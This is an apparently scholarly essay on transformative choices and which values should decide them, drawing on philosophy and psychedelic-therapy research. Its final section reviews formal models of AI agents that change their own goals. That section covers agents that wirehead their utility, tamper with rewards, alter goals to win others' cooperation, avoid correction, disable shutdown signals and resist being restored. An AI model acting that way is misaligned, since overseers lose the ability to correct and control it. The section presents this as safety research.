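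This is good evidence that people want to know what parenthood is like. It is weaker evidence that this knowledge would determine their choice, because a preview of a day in the future would also reveal much about their relationship, career and finances. Researchers could separate the two kinds of information by also offering a preview that shows the future family's circumstances but not how it feels to live in them. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) reports further results supporting the view that people care about subjective value.

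If Chituc and colleagues are right, the low ratings show how people cope with their ignorance, and Paul can still say that people are leaving out something that matters to them. But both sets of ratings come from people imagining a decision. The parents Reuter and Messerli surveyed gave similar answers about their own past decisions, except that they put less weight on costs. Their answers, however, depend on memory.

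### Consent to a change of worldview

A doctor who offers psilocybin for depression has to describe an experience that the patient probably can't imagine. Smith and Sisti argue in *Ethics and Ego Dissolution* (2021) that the consent process should be more thorough because the drug may change patients' personality and worldview as well as their symptoms. Agreeing to treatment for depression does not mean agreeing to a change in religion. If a patient is a devout Catholic, losing her faith could end friendships and strain her marriage even if her depression lifts, so she has reason to want to know about the risk beforehand, however small it is.

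Doctors can't tell a patient considering psilocybin what it would be like to see the world differently. But patients regularly consent to things they can't imagine, such as a first general anaesthetic or the loss of a limb, by relying on what happened to other people. The harder problem is that nobody knows how likely a lasting change in worldview is for a patient like her, or which way it would go. Sjöstedt-Hughes (2023) notes in *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* that psychedelics have even strengthened belief in physicalism in some documented cases.

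In Nayak and colleagues' prospective survey, average metaphysical beliefs and religious outlook hardly changed, which supports the view some people hold that warnings about conversion are overstated. But large changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the averages, and first-time users, as many patients will be, did seem to move away from materialism. An honest warning would tell patients that some people's beliefs have changed a lot, that most people's probably change little, and that nobody has a reliable figure for the risk.

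The wording of the warning may lead people to expect a change, as in a trial, and a frightening description could make the session worse. Villiger argues that imagining an outcome influences how people later experience it, and that optimistic expectations tend to help. Doctors therefore have a reason to word the warning carefully, but not to leave out the risk.

Therapists can also reduce the risk by not taking sides on metaphysical questions. Matthew Johnson, who later criticized the clergy trial, argued in *Consciousness, Religion, and Gurus* (2021) that clinicians should keep their own spiritual beliefs out of the treatment and religious objects, such as statues of the Buddha, out of the room. Patients would then be less likely to take on a therapist's outlook while unusually open to suggestion. This advice is harder to follow when a patient asks whether the presence she met was real.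 A therapist who says only that this is for her to decide stays neutral but may leave her to struggle with the question alone, as many people in the ontological-shock interviews did.

Sjöstedt-Hughes proposes offering such patients an optional discussion of metaphysics in the sessions after the drug. The discussion would use a chart of established positions, including physicalism, idealism and dualism, with a separate row for panpsychism because it can be combined with several of the others. A patient who felt that the whole universe was conscious could learn that philosophers have defended similar views for centuries, and what the objections to those views are.

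The chart covers a range of views, but the discussion has a less neutral purpose, because Sjöstedt-Hughes expects patients to benefit for longer if they have less reason to dismiss their experience as a delusion. He describes this as a conjecture that researchers can test. Some patients may be right to dismiss their experience. Others may not want to discuss it, since some people Argyri and colleagues interviewed improved only after they stopped looking for an explanation. The discussion also comes too late to inform the decision to have the experience, unless therapists offer a version beforehand. Doing so might suggest to patients the ideas that therapists are trying not to impose.

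Another proposal is to ask for consent in stages. A patient might start with a small dose, discuss it with the therapist, and then decide whether to take a larger one. This would give her some of the first-hand knowledge that Paul thinks she lacks. But it is hard to find a dose from which she can learn enough without being changed by it. In the King's College trial, people who took 10 mg reported about as much change in their values as those who took 25 mg, so even 10 mg could change hers. A dose of 5 mg has only mild effects, and she may learn little from it about what a full dose is like.

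Asking for consent again before each full session is easier to arrange, and some people do stop when asked, as Rita Powell did in the clergy trial. By the second session a patient knows much more about what she is agreeing to. But if the first session has already changed what she cares about, she will decide about the second with values she did not have when she agreed to the treatment.

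## Which values should decide when the choice will change them

Paul's argument depends on people not knowing what a new life would be like, but even exact knowledge would not always settle what to do. In *Big Decisions*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, as he had foreseen, and was happy. He now approved of having a boring parent's preferences, which he had not wanted beforehand. Ullmann-Margalit asks how anyone could judge whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf they would be answering.

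More information would not have helped him, because he and the father he would become disagree about how good the life is, even if they agree about what it is like. Suppose he could have spent a year inside his future, feeling everything the father would feel, and then returned with his old preferences. He would have learned that the father loved quiet evenings at home and didn't miss going out. He could still have thought this was a poor thing to be content with.

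Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, mentions deciding between the two sets of preferences by asking how the man's ideal self would rank them if it knew every relevant fact. But the man and the father already agree on the facts, so the ideal self would need some further value to rank the preferences, and the man and the father would presumably disagree about that value too.

### Opting, converting and drifting

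In *Opting* (1985), an earlier version of her argument, Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She calls a big decision "opting" if it is likely to transform the person's core beliefs and desires, it is impossible or prohibitively hard to reverse, and the person knows both things when deciding. The rejected option also keeps a "shadow presence" in their life, and they may go on measuring their success against it. Her possible examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved.

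On the usual account, an action is rational if it best satisfies a person's desires, given their beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit calls these beliefs and desires the person's "rationality base". Opting replaces this base, so the same decision can be rational on the old base and irrational on the new one, or the reverse. In 1985 she added that people can't know beforehand what their new base will be, which is close to Paul's argument. The example of the man who became a boring father shows that the old and new bases can conflict even when people do know.

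People who are converting also realize their lives are about to change, but they feel they have no choice. Afterwards they typically see their old life as wrong or wicked. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is Ratisbonne, the freethinker who became a Catholic within minutes of entering a church. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, who were Jewish, became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, and she counts this as a decision rather than a conversion.

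A person who drifts makes a series of small decisions and sees only in retrospect that together they set the course of their life. Ullmann-Margalit cites a study in which lawbreakers had often drifted into criminal careers without ever deciding to become criminals.

Most of Miller and C'de Baca's quantum changers were converting in this sense, since three-quarters felt the experience came from outside themselves. They didn't choose the change, so nobody can ask which values they should have used to choose it. The question does arise for a patient whose doctor has told her that psilocybin might change what she cares about. It can also arise after a conversion, when the person decides whether to join a congregation that will maintain the new values.

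Opting and converting may be harder to tell apart than people remember. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find opting so hard to face that they sometimes arrange for one option to seem inevitable. If she is right, some people who say they had no choice did make one.

### Why being glad afterwards proves little

The later self's approval doesn't show that a change was good, even though that self has lived both lives. Nearly all of Miller and C'de Baca's participants called their change positive, but successful brainwashing would also leave its victim satisfied. If a captor teaches a prisoner to value loyalty to the regime above everything else, the prisoner will judge his re-education by that standard and be grateful for it.

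Some invented numbers illustrate how strong his gratitude is as evidence. Suppose a change is equally likely to have improved someone's values or to have replaced them with others that are no better. If 95% of people in both situations would be glad afterwards, learning that someone is glad leaves the chance of improvement at 50%. If only 60% of those with no better values would be glad, the chance rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. With those same figures, regret would be much stronger evidence, lowering the chance to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. On these figures, one person like Elijah, who wanted to be as he was before his ontological shock, should worry a prospective user more than one contented person should reassure them.

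Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, finds a different mistake in the thought "I'll be glad I did it". His example is Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will avoid that risk but have a different child. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she didn't have the other.

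Suppose that if she conceives now, she will later rate life with her child at 70 and the life she could have had with the healthy child at 40. She will be glad she didn't wait. But if she waits, she will rate her life with the healthy child at 90. She should compare the 70 with the 90, because each is her rating of the life she would then be living. The 40 is irrelevant because it is her rating of a life she would not have.

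Regret can mislead in the same way. In an example of Pettigrew's, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards until she thought the book bad, but if she didn't write it, her standards would stay as they are and she would wish she had written it. She would have regrets either way, so expecting to regret writing it is no reason not to write it.

Pettigrew's correction does not deal with brainwashing, though, because the prisoner might rate his new life at 95 while living it.

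### Telling a correction from a replacement

One proposal is that a change corrects someone's values if their earlier self could have accepted the reasons for it. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* discusses Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people in the American West. He came to see courage as listening in order to learn what the Crow had to do to keep their lands. He allied them with the US government against the Sioux, their traditional enemy, and they survived as a nation. A young warrior with the old idea of courage might have hated this, but he could have seen the point of it if he already cared about the Crow's survival. Newton's change also passes this test. He already disliked the chains while he commanded slave ships, so an argument against the trade could have started from something he valued.

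The test is too strict for people whose values are very narrow. Chang imagines a narcissist who has a child and, for the first time, cares about someone else for that person's own sake. If he previously cared only about himself, he would not have accepted any reason that leads to this change, yet the change looks like an improvement.

The test can also be too lenient. A cult recruiter who promises a lonely student friends and a purpose gives reasons the student accepts. It helps to require that the reasons also be true and still sustain the new values. If the student finds few real friends and stays because he has lost touch with everyone outside, the change fails the test.

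A stricter version of the test requires the earlier self to want the new values. Pettigrew describes Giang, who is serious about everything and would like to be a little less so. He plans to spend more time with his friend Gail, expecting to pick up some of her frivolity. His change passes easily, but the boring father's fails because he had considered the preferences he would acquire and did not want them. The father's later happiness is only weak evidence that the stricter test is wrong, because his new preferences would have made him happy with the result whether or not the test is right.

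Another proposal is to check whether the person can return to their earlier values. Chang discusses Ulysses, who wanted to live but knew that the Sirens' song would make him steer for the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. In Homer's story, the danger passes once the ship is out of earshot. A preference that disappears as soon as the influence stops is a poor basis for a permanent decision, so there is good reason to wait some months after a retreat before giving away one's savings.

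Thorough brainwashing and becoming a parent might both change someone for life, so permanence doesn't show that a change was brainwashing. The freedom to leave is also little help to someone who no longer wants to leave. Reversibility therefore does more to limit the harm from a mistake than to help people recognize one.

Ullmann-Margalit recommends small, reversible steps for this reason, such as living with someone before marrying them, or teaching abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. But each step may change the person who decides on the next. A lawyer who bends a rule, gets used to it and then bends a bigger one may approve of every step and end up doing something she would have refused to do at the start. She could write down beforehand what would count as going too far, and ask a friend to hold her to it.

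The most useful proposal is to consider the process that caused the change. A captor who uses isolation and fear to change a prisoner's values could have used them to instil the opposite values, so the result depends on what the captor wanted. But a manager who resigns after seeing how his factory treats its workers is responding to facts about the factory, and would have stayed if it had treated them well.

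Some changes caused by a drug pass this test. If a patient would have left with different ideals after seeing a different therapist, the therapist's outlook explains the change. But if she realizes during the session that she has neglected her brother for years, she can call him and ask whether he agrees. The neglect happened before she took the drug, even if the drug made her notice it.

Parental love is a harder case for the test. Deborah would have bonded with whichever child she had, so her devotion doesn't depend on any special fact about that child, yet few people would call it a corruption of her values. Old values can fail the test too. If a banker's ambition comes entirely from his father's praise, it would be unfair to demand a better origin from whatever replaces it. The test works best as a way to compare the origins of the old and new values. It also explains what is wrong with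 brainwashing even if the victim stays happy for life. But often neither set of values will have a clearly better origin, and the person will still have to choose.

### A weighted sum of selves

The simplest rule is to decide by one's present values. Chang points out that standard theories of choice already allow present values to take account of future ones. If a woman who dreads motherhood learns that she would probably be ecstatic as a mother, she can give this as much weight as she now thinks it should have.

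The philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman shows that the rule that present values decide favors whichever self is making the choice. The nobleman is a socialist and wants to give his future wealth to the peasants. He expects to become conservative with age, so he plans a contract that only his wife can revoke, and asks her never to revoke it. By this rule, he may bind his older self. But once he is old and conservative, the same rule implies that he should get out of the contract if he can.

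Pettigrew counts the values of a person's past and future selves as well as those of the current self. He compares the person to a corporation made up of all these selves, with the current self as its chief executive. The current self estimates how likely each outcome is and values each one by taking a weighted average of the ratings that the selves in that outcome would give it.

Suppose someone is considering a change and leaves past selves out of it:

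| | Present self's rating | Later self's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Staying the same | 10 | 10 |
| Changing | 4 | 12 |

The later self in the first row is the person who never changed, and the one in the second row is the person who did. If the present self has weight w and the later self has the rest, the scores are:

Staying: 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10

Changing: 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w

Changing scores higher than staying if 12 − 8w is above 10, which requires w to be below 0.25. With equal weights, changing scores 8, so the person should stay as they are.

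The threshold can also be much less demanding. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and a job in conservation. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5, but police work would make her value conformity more, and she would come to rate police work at 10. She should join the police if her present self gets less than five-sevenths of the weight.

Pettigrew suggests setting the weights by how closely the selves are connected through shared memories, beliefs and values. Past selves can also count, especially if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the Open for Debate blog, he acknowledges that these considerations do not fix exact weights, so two people with the same ratings could make opposite choices and both be rational.

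Connectedness gives some protection against brainwashing, because the prisoner's new self shares few values with the old one and so gets little weight. But if the new self would rate its life at 100 and the other ratings stay as in the table, re-education scores higher unless the present self has at least about 94% of the weight. Connectedness measures only how far apart two sets of values are, and a great improvement can be as far away as a great corruption. Raising the present self's weight that high would therefore also rule out the narcissist's change, since he has little in common with the loving father he would become.

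The sum also assumes that the selves' ratings are on the same scale. Numbers for value have no natural unit, and Pettigrew compares averaging them carelessly to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. In the example, the changed self's 12 might really be worth 24 on the present self's scale:

Changing: 4w + 24(1 − w) = 24 − 20w

This is above 10 whenever w is below 0.7. With equal weights, changing now scores 14, so the person should change. Only the conversion between the scales has changed, not anyone's preferences about the two lives.

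According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew tries to solve this by matching intervals on the selves' scales. To see how something like this could work, suppose both selves would mind a migraine equally. If avoiding one is worth 1 point on the present self's scale and 2 on the later self's, we halve the later self's numbers, so a 24 becomes a 12. This depends on finding something that matters equally to both selves, which a migraine would not if the later self had come to see pain as a spiritual exercise. The Encyclopedia adds that research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are difficult.

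Pettigrew himself raises another problem, which is that an option's score can depend on how finely its outcomes are described. He imagines adopting a girl called Sophie without knowing whether she will turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. If he considers only whether to adopt, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he treats Sophie the introvert and Sophie the extrovert as separate outcomes, adopting falls to 0. In the example, his later selves come to prefer the temperament they think she probably has, and they may be wrong. He proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail that no past, present or future self would care about any further detail. But this requires working out what matters to selves who don't exist yet.

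Paul's main objection, according to the Encyclopedia, is that Pettigrew treats future selves as if they were other people, when a woman deciding whether to become a mother is not dividing money among strangers. Pettigrew largely accepts the comparison. In Open for Debate, he describes what the woman owes her other selves as akin to a moral duty, and notes that Hume and, on some readings, the Buddhist tradition also denied that a person is a single, unchanging self. He could add that refusing to weigh the selves still assigns them weights, because someone who follows only her present values has set w at 1. Paul may be right that the sum leaves out what it is like to become someone else, but she would still have to say how much that person's view should count.

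### Working towards a value

Pettigrew's sum compares two finished sets of values, while the philosopher Agnes Callard is more interested in people who are partway between them. In the Encyclopedia's summary of her 2018 book, an aspirant acts on a "proleptic" reason, a provisional reason that points to something good that the person only dimly grasps so far. For example, someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet taste what the experts taste. She goes to tastings because she suspects there is something to appreciate, and if she succeeds, she comes to value wine for itself. Because she already wants the new value and works to acquire it, her later values don't have to override her present ones.

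Callard's account fits slow changes best, but she argues that many changes that look sudden are also part of a longer process. A couple's decision to have a child may seem sudden, but they have often spent years thinking and learning about parenthood. Newton also fits the account surprisingly well, since he began by assuming that the Christian story was true and kept reading.

For the minority of Miller and C'de Baca's participants who had been expecting or hoping for such an experience, it may have ended a search. But the aspiration account does not fit the majority, who were completely surprised, because an aspirant deliberately tries to become a certain kind of person. A defender could use James's idea that motives develop unnoticed to argue that these people had been aspiring without knowing it, but that would stretch the idea of aspiration too far.

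Aspiration may better explain what happens after a surprise. A man who suddenly feels that all living things matter might have only a vague idea of what that requires of him. He could spend the next ten years finding out, by changing his diet or his job and learning which changes he can keep up. The experience would then have given him a proleptic reason, and the effort that followed would be his own.

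The chief worry about Callard's account is that a dimly grasped good may turn out to be worthless. A recruit who half-sees enlightenment in a cult's teaching seems to have the same kind of reason as the wine student. Callard's defender can reply that slow effort gives people many chances to find this out. The wine student can test whether she can tell two wines apart without seeing the labels, and give up if she can't. The recruit's teachers may discourage any similar test. But the reply is weaker for values that have no such test, because the training is changing the person who judges the progress.

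### Choosing as a commitment

According to Chang, the choice itself can sometimes transform the person who makes it. She imagines a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. Life there will probably change the surgeon, but Chang thinks the decision to go may already have changed her.

Chang's explanation starts with what she calls given reasons, which a person has whatever they choose. Sometimes these don't settle the choice because the options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. She tests for this by improving one option slightly. If having a child and staying childless were exactly equal, the offer of a part-time nanny would make having a child the better option. For many people the offer wouldn't decide it, so for them the two options weren't equal.

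Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason for one of them by committing to something about it, such as the bond between parent and child. This can make having a child the option she has most reason to choose, and her values have then changed through something she did. If she has a child because all her friends are having them, or picks an option arbitrarily, she has made no commitment, and any transformation that follows is something that happens to her.

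One objection is that people could then give themselves a reason to do anything. Chang cites the philosopher Jerry Cohen's example of a mafioso who decides to shoot off his enemy's kneecaps and so gains a reason to do it. She replies that commitments count only when the given reasons don't settle the choice, and the mafioso has strong given reasons not to shoot anyone.

This deals with the mafioso but does not resolve many hard cases. In the table above, the present self rates staying at 10 and changing at 4, so her reasons clearly favour staying and she has nothing to settle by commitment. Chang would let her consider the later self's 12 as a fact about the future, which might bring the options close enough to be on a par. But its weight would depend on her present values, which brings back the rule Pettigrew was trying to improve on.

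Chang's account fits sudden change better than Callard's does, because a person can commit in a moment. It is harder to apply to experiences that nobody chose. The woman who heard a voice telling her that she didn't have to drink any more might count as having committed herself to sobriety at that moment. Chang allows that people can be unaware of their commitments, like a man who thinks of himself as a carefree bachelor but would give up his life for his partner of several decades. But if commitments can be unconscious, it becomes hard to tell a woman who committed herself from one whose desire to drink vanished, and Chang's account depends on that difference.

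## Formal models of an artificial agent that can change its own values

Philosophers disagree about which of a person's values should decide a choice that will change those values. The designer of an artificial agent can program a rule for such choices and then work out mathematically what the agent will do. Researchers have studied several such rules, partly because a capable system might find a way to replace its goal with an easier one.

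### Three ways to score a changed future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. At every step the agent acts on the world and also chooses its utility function for the next step, which can be the current one. The paper compares three kinds of agent, which differ in whether they score the future by their present or later utility function and in whether they foresee that a new utility function will change how they act.

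Suppose an agent runs a nature reserve and values the number of species living there. It could rewrite itself to value the number of visitors instead. If it keeps its current values, the future will score 5 by those values. If it rewrites itself, it will build car parks, and the future will score 2 by its current values and 9 by the new ones.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Foresees acting differently | Staying | Changing | Choice |
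|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later values | Makes no difference | 5 | 9 | Changes |
| Ignorant | Present values | No | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present values | Yes | 5 | 2 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent would adopt a utility function that gives 1 to everything. In the model, each step earns between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a constant factor. If that factor is 0.9, a perfect score at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10. The new utility function gets the agent all 10, and Everitt and colleagues prove that it can't do better. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 whoever wins. The program then has no reason to play well, and in the worst case its only goal is to survive so that it keeps getting the perfect score.

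The ignorant agent expects to run the reserve in the same way whichever utility function it installs, so it values both options at 5, when changing would actually leave it with 2. It has no motive either to change or to avoid changing, so it could damage itself by accident. Designers could build such an agent unintentionally by giving it a model of the world in which its actions never affect the agent itself.

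The realistic agent predicts that changing its values would lower the score to 2, so it refuses. In terms of Pettigrew's weighted sum, it gives all the weight to its present self.

### What the theorem proves

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued informally that intelligent systems would protect their goals, because a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an early proof of this for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so is a strict improvement. The theorem in the 2016 paper also covers changes that are only as good as no change. It applies to a realistic agent that starts with the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions. However the agent modifies itself, its actions will always be as good, by its original utility function, as those the original policy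 would have chosen. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster, since that does no harm.

In the proof, the agent's current action includes the choice of its next policy. If a new policy would do worse by the original utility function in some situation the agent might meet, installing it scores lower than keeping the old one. An agent that always picks the best action will therefore never install it, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

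The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent starts with an optimal policy.
- It knows what each modification would do to its later behaviour.
- Its utility function does not reward or punish self-modification, and the world does not respond to it.

The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent's own actions lead to, so a modified agent might behave badly if it were put in any other situation.

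The world often responds to what an agent values. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out that an agent whose goal is visible to others may change that goal to convince them that it will cooperate. Suppose a neighbour will hand over a wetland only to a manager that values visitors, and the wetland would add 4 to the species score. Changing its values is then worth 2 + 4 = 6 by the agent's present values, so even a realistic agent changes them.

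The assumption of perfect choice matters more, because no real system meets it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers an agent that sometimes picks an option slightly worse than the best. Suppose the agent will accept any option that looks at most 0.01 worse, and its discount factor is again 0.9. A loss of 1 point 44 steps ahead is discounted to 0.9⁴⁴, just under 0.01, so the agent may accept a modification that causes it. At 66 steps ahead, it may accept one that loses all 10 points. In the worst case, the agent's departure from its original goal therefore grows exponentially.

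Other imperfections are less dangerous. An agent that always picks the best action according to a slightly wrong utility function keeps that function, so the damage doesn't grow. If the error is 0.01 per step, the agent loses at most 0.2 points. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that many imperfect agents would do better.

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. On the paper's view, she can leave the button alone without being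 irrational, because by the second day she no longer has the goal. The critic replies that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants a blue wall.

The critic is right if Marian wants a blue wall. The realistic agent's goals are like this because it scores the whole future by its current values. But an agent could have a goal that matters only while the agent has it, and it would lose nothing by dropping that goal. Whether an agent protects its values therefore depends on how it scores the future, which its designers may be able to choose.

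### Agents that accept correction

The realistic agent always judges by its present values, which works well only if those values are right. If the reserve's owners had wanted it to value visitors all along, the agent would resist their correction as firmly as it would resist sabotage. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning.

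The 2019 paper illustrates the problem with a grid world. The designers want an agent to push diamonds into a goal area, but they have mistakenly programmed it to value rocks, and walking past the user corrects the mistake. A realistic agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. An ignorant agent, which plans as though its values will never change, has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past and ends up collecting diamonds. However, the ignorant agent also won't protect its values from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether protecting the agent's values or correcting them matters more.

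Another approach is to make the agent uncertain whether its present values are right. The realistic agent predicts how a changed version of itself would act, then scores the result by its present utility function. An uncertain agent can still make this prediction, but it can't rely on the score, because its present utility function is only an estimate of the right one. The score of 2 shows how good the future would be if that estimate were correct.

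Suppose the reserve agent thinks there is a probability p that it ought to value visitors, and that staying as it is would score 1 by that standard:

Staying: 5(1 − p) + 1p = 5 − 4p

Changing: 2(1 − p) + 9p = 2 + 7p

Changing is better if p is above 3/11, or about 27%. A request from the owners is evidence about what the agent ought to value, and could easily raise p above that. The sum resembles Pettigrew's and, like his, needs both sets of scores to be on the same scale. But p is a probability that evidence can raise or lower, whereas Pettigrew's weights are shares given to different selves.

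*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to show when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide. Suppose it thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will stop the plan if it is bad. The paper proves that if the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

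The result is less reassuring if people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 40%. If the robot becomes 95% sure that its plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it will wait only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time. The paper's example is a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. An agent that is wrongly confident in its values would also refuse to let its designers switch it off.

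Even when an agent is uncertain about the right values, its designers must specify a fixed rule for how a person's behaviour counts as evidence about those values. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can't learn this rule from its own data. The agent may ignore a correction it judges uninformative, or pressure people into revealing more about what they want. The realistic agent's reasoning would also give it a motive to protect the rule.

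Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to make an agent accept changes without requiring it to be uncertain. "Corrigible" is the usual term for an agent that does not resist correction through approved channels. In one example, an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. Going straight there and refusing any request is worth 10 to the agent, making a detour to disable the signal is worth 8, and going straight there but obeying is worth 6, so the agent will refuse. If the designers forbid refusal, it will take the detour, and if they reward it for shutting down, it may trigger the request on purpose.

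Hudson lets the agent refuse without penalty and rewards each route as though the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. If the bonus is 0.1, going straight there and accepting earns 10.1, while the detour earns at most 8.1. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later. The method assumes that blocking a request always reduces the agent's reward at least slightly. More importantly, the agent would accept a bad change as readily as a good one, as long as it came through the approved channel. Whoever controls that channel must then decide whose values should determine the change.

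### When the agent's model of the world changes

An agent can also work out its existing values in more detail, which even a realistic agent has reason to do. In London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realize that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. One way of dividing the orange is then much better than any option either had seen. London and Mohseni prove that costless reflection of this kind has positive expected value if the agent thinks it might find such differences and its present rating of an option equals the average rating it expects to give after reflecting. For example, an option rated 5 might turn out to include equally likely versions worth 3 and 7, and the agent can then pick the 7.

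The reserve agent fails the second condition, because it expects its rating of a reserve full of visitors to rise from 2 to 9. London and Mohseni accordingly exclude transformative experiences and consider only commitments the agent already endorses.

Their agent can always describe its old options in the new, finer terms, but in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), the old terms may disappear. An ontology here is an agent's model of what the world contains. De Blanc imagines an agent that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its utility function calculates from the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its utility function hasn't changed, but the new model may not contain the atoms that the function needs as input. This is an ontological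 crisis, and the agent can't plan until it resolves it.

De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new model into states in the old one, and then using the old utilities. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It assigns utility 1 to being at the right end and 0 to being anywhere else. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

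A computer program searches for a translation in each direction that makes the two models agree as closely as possible. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the result of a move there and translates back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. The best translation de Blanc found looks like this:

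| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, which seems correct. If it had instead valued the four old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle cell would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also preserves only distinctions present in the old model. If the new model showed that the right-hand cell was sometimes on fire, a translation based on the old model might still give the burning cell a utility of 1. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) addresses the more basic question of when translation is possible, giving conditions that guarantee that one agent's concepts are a function of another's,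 even if the two model the same environment differently. An agent could use such a guarantee to find its old concept in a new theory, but not to decide whether the concept still deserved the same value.

De Blanc's problem differs from epistemic transformation, which he does not discuss. Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, will learn how much she likes red when she sees it. The agent in the corridor could know everything about all five cells, and stand in each for a year, without learning their utilities. It needs a rule for applying its old values to the new cells, and more experience won't provide one unless the agent already has a way to derive values from experience. The practical difficulty is similar, since neither the agent nor Mary, before she leaves the room, has a value to put into the calculation.

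The closest human parallel is probably the ontological shock that Argyri and colleagues studied. A woman whose main aim is to do God's will has a similar problem if she stops believing in God. She might translate her aim into helping other people, or decide that nothing can replace it, and her new belief alone doesn't determine which. Someone who cares about all conscious beings and comes to think that plants are conscious has no such crisis, because the old value still applies, but to many more things. De Blanc notes that people face ontological crises too, and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values.

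### Testing a change on a copy

Engineers can copy a software agent, change the copy's values and watch what the copy does while keeping the original, which no one can do with a person. None of the formal models described so far includes this option, but it would remove much of the ignorance that Paul's argument depends on.

The copy starts out identical to the original, so its results are much better evidence of what would happen to the original than other parents' experiences are for a prospective mother. The engineers can also run an unchanged copy in the same conditions, which gives them the comparison group that most studies of sudden value change lacked. They have an exact record of the old values, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory. If the outcome depends partly on chance, they can run a thousand copies and see the range of results.

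Testing a copy would still leave the agent ignorant of some things. A short test can miss slow damage, just as Tětek and colleagues' imperfect agent doesn't notice some losses because they are dozens of steps ahead. A copy might also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. And if the agent is conscious, records of what the copy did may not show what it is like to be the copy. The original could take on the copy's memories, but it might take on some of the copy's values too.

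Restoring the old version may be hard, because a changed copy that is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense will score the future by its new values and so have a reason to resist. The engineers would need to prevent the copy from gaining control over their ability to restore the old version. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also discusses the danger that an AI system might act in the real world while it is being tested.

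Even a perfect test would not settle whose values should be used to judge the result. For the reserve agent, it would confirm that the changed future scores 2 by the original's values and 9 by the copy's. If the original decides, it will reject the change, as the realistic agent does. If the copy decides, it will approve the change, but so would a copy that gave every outcome a perfect score. The owners could decide instead, but they would be judging by their own values. As with Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father, the original and the copy can agree on every fact about the new life and still disagree about whether it is good.

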